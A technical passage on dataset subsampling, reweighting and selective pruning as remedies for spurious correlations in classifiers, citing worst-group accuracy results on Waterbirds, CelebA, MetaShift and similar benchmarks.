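Subsampling and reweighting performed almost equally well after tuning. But subsampling hardly needed the tuning, and it took 5 minutes per pass through the data instead of 33. Tuning also improved ordinary training so much that subsampling beat it by only 3.6 points on Waterbirds. Much larger reported gains therefore come partly from comparisons with weak baselines.

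Early stopping makes reweighting resemble subsampling. Idrissi and colleagues implemented reweighting by drawing examples from each group equally often, with repeats. In one pass over CelebA, such a sampler draws each photograph of a blond man about 29 times on average, but draws only about 43% of the photographs in the largest group at least once. If training stops early, the model has therefore trained on only part of the majority.

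The tuning depended on group labels. When Idrissi and colleagues instead chose settings by average validation accuracy, subsampling lost 10.4 points and reweighting lost 17.2. An engineer who has no group labels for training may still need them for a validation set.

Balancing only the classes requires no group labels, but it can delete minority-group examples. LaBonte and colleagues found that it helped on CelebA and hurt on Waterbirds. In CelebA, the rare blond men belong to the smaller class, so cutting the larger class keeps all 1,387 of them and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. In Waterbirds, landbirds are the larger class, and cutting them to match the number of waterbirds leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. Showing the smaller class more often, instead of deleting data, made worst-group accuracy collapse during long training on CelebA and CivilComments,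 probably because the models overfitted the few minority examples in the smaller class.

### Equal size, different composition

Comparing a balanced subset with a random one of the same size separates the effect of skew from that of size. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* makes this comparison using 10% of each of four image datasets. The groups in the balanced subsets are as close to equal in size as the available images allow. Each cell shows worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, both in percent.

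| Dataset | All data | Random tenth | Group-balanced tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2 / 98.0 | 62.2 / 96.7 | 92.7 / 93.7 |
| UrbanCars | 66.0 / 83.3 | 51.1 / 76.1 | 84.0 / 86.6 |
| MetaShift | 73.2 / 87.3 | 66.0 / 81.8 | 70.1 / 81.1 |
| Coloured digits | 56.6 / 76.0 | 1.8 / 24.8 | 71.7 / 87.6 |

The balanced tenth did better than the random tenth in the worst group on every dataset, by 30 points on Waterbirds. Since both contain the same number of images, their composition must explain the difference. On MetaShift, though, the balanced tenth did worse than the full dataset, so the harm from deleting images outweighed the benefit of balancing.

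The random tenth also gives evidence about shrinking a dataset proportionally, which the text experiments lacked. On Waterbirds, average accuracy fell by about one point and worst-group accuracy by 19. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, also found that the gap between average and worst-group accuracy widened as random subsets of Waterbirds shrank. They kept the number of training steps fixed, so shorter training cannot explain the wider gap. On this dataset, a smaller training set with the same pattern makes the failure worse. The likely reason is again the shortage of counterexamples, since a random tenth contains only a few of the 56 waterbirds on land.

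The higher averages after balancing on cars and digits do not mean that balancing improved in-distribution accuracy. If the digit test had the same skew as the training data, 0.995, the colour rule alone would score 99.5%. The test must contain a much higher proportion of counterexamples. On Waterbirds, where the average reflects the training proportions, balancing lowered it by about four points.

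### Which examples to delete

Random deletion treats all majority examples alike, but some contribute much more to the shortcut. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) added a line to 100 images from one CIFAR-10 class, or 0.2% of the training set, and to the test images of a second class. The network assigned nearly all the altered test images to the first class when the 100 training images were the hardest to recognise without the line, but almost none when they were the easiest. With the easiest images, the network relied on the line early in training but stopped once it had learned the objects. A plausible explanation is that an easily recognised object leaves little error for the line to reduce.

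They found the same pattern in faces. In a version of CelebA where the task is to classify gender, 10% of the men in the training set wore glasses and none of the women did. Deleting the hardest tenth of the men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses, but deleting up to 97% of these men, starting with the easiest, did not help. So the choice of examples to delete can matter far more than the number deleted.

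When the spurious signal is weak, as here, examples with glasses are spread evenly over the range of difficulty, so the engineer can delete the hardest examples in each class without knowing who wears glasses. When the signal is strong, as in Waterbirds, the hardest examples are mostly counterexamples, and deleting them would remove the evidence against the shortcut. Mulchandani and Kim therefore used group labels to delete only hard majority examples. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.8% to 90.9% but lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 92.5%. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 75.9% and average accuracy fell by less than two points. Random subsampling had helped little on MultiNLI in experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, which suggests that which examples are deleted matters there, although the two set-ups differ.

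Dharmasiri and colleagues studied coreset selection, which aims to find a small subset that can replace the full dataset. Many such methods keep the hardest examples, the opposite of what Mulchandani and Kim recommend. With 40% of the data kept, choosing the hardest examples, as ranked by one common score, beat choosing at random on six of ten datasets, tied on one and did worse on three. This raised worst-group accuracy from 58.2% to 74.6% on Waterbirds but lowered it from 58.9% to 38.3% on CelebA.

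The two recommendations are compatible because one concerns difficulty across the whole dataset and the other concerns difficulty within a group. Keeping the hardest examples overall can help because many of them are counterexamples, and including these reduces the skew. Dharmasiri and colleagues also took a fixed number of examples from each group, so that difficulty could not affect the skew. Choosing the hardest examples in each group then generally gave lower worst-group accuracy than choosing random or easy ones.

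Hard examples are especially risky in small subsets because some are mislabelled or very unusual. Keeping the hardest examples helped only when the subset was larger than about 10% of Waterbirds or UrbanCars, or about 40% of MetaShift or CivilComments. Below those sizes, worst-group accuracy was poor even though these subsets had the lowest skew. Keeping the easiest examples often gave high average accuracy despite failure on the minority.

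Some newer methods try to choose which examples to keep without using group labels. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* trains one network to rely on the spurious feature, by giving more weight to examples the network already fits easily, and then trains a second network to learn what the first one misses. The method uses the first network's losses to find likely counterexamples, which it keeps, and the second network's losses to estimate how hard each core feature is to learn. With a tenth of Waterbirds, it reached 91.9% accuracy in the worst group and 92.8% on average, nearly as good as balancing with group labels. *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates which training examples cause the failures on minority groups and removes only a small number of them.

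Methods like these matter most when the smallest group is tiny, because plain subsampling cuts every other group to that size. In MultiNLI, it would leave about 9,100 of 206,000 sentence pairs. Balancing several patterns at once discards even more data, since each additional two-valued feature doubles the number of groups. In the two-shortcut version of UrbanCars, where both shortcuts mislead in only 0.25% of images, cutting all eight groups to the size of the smallest would keep 1% of the dataset if the two classes are equal in size.
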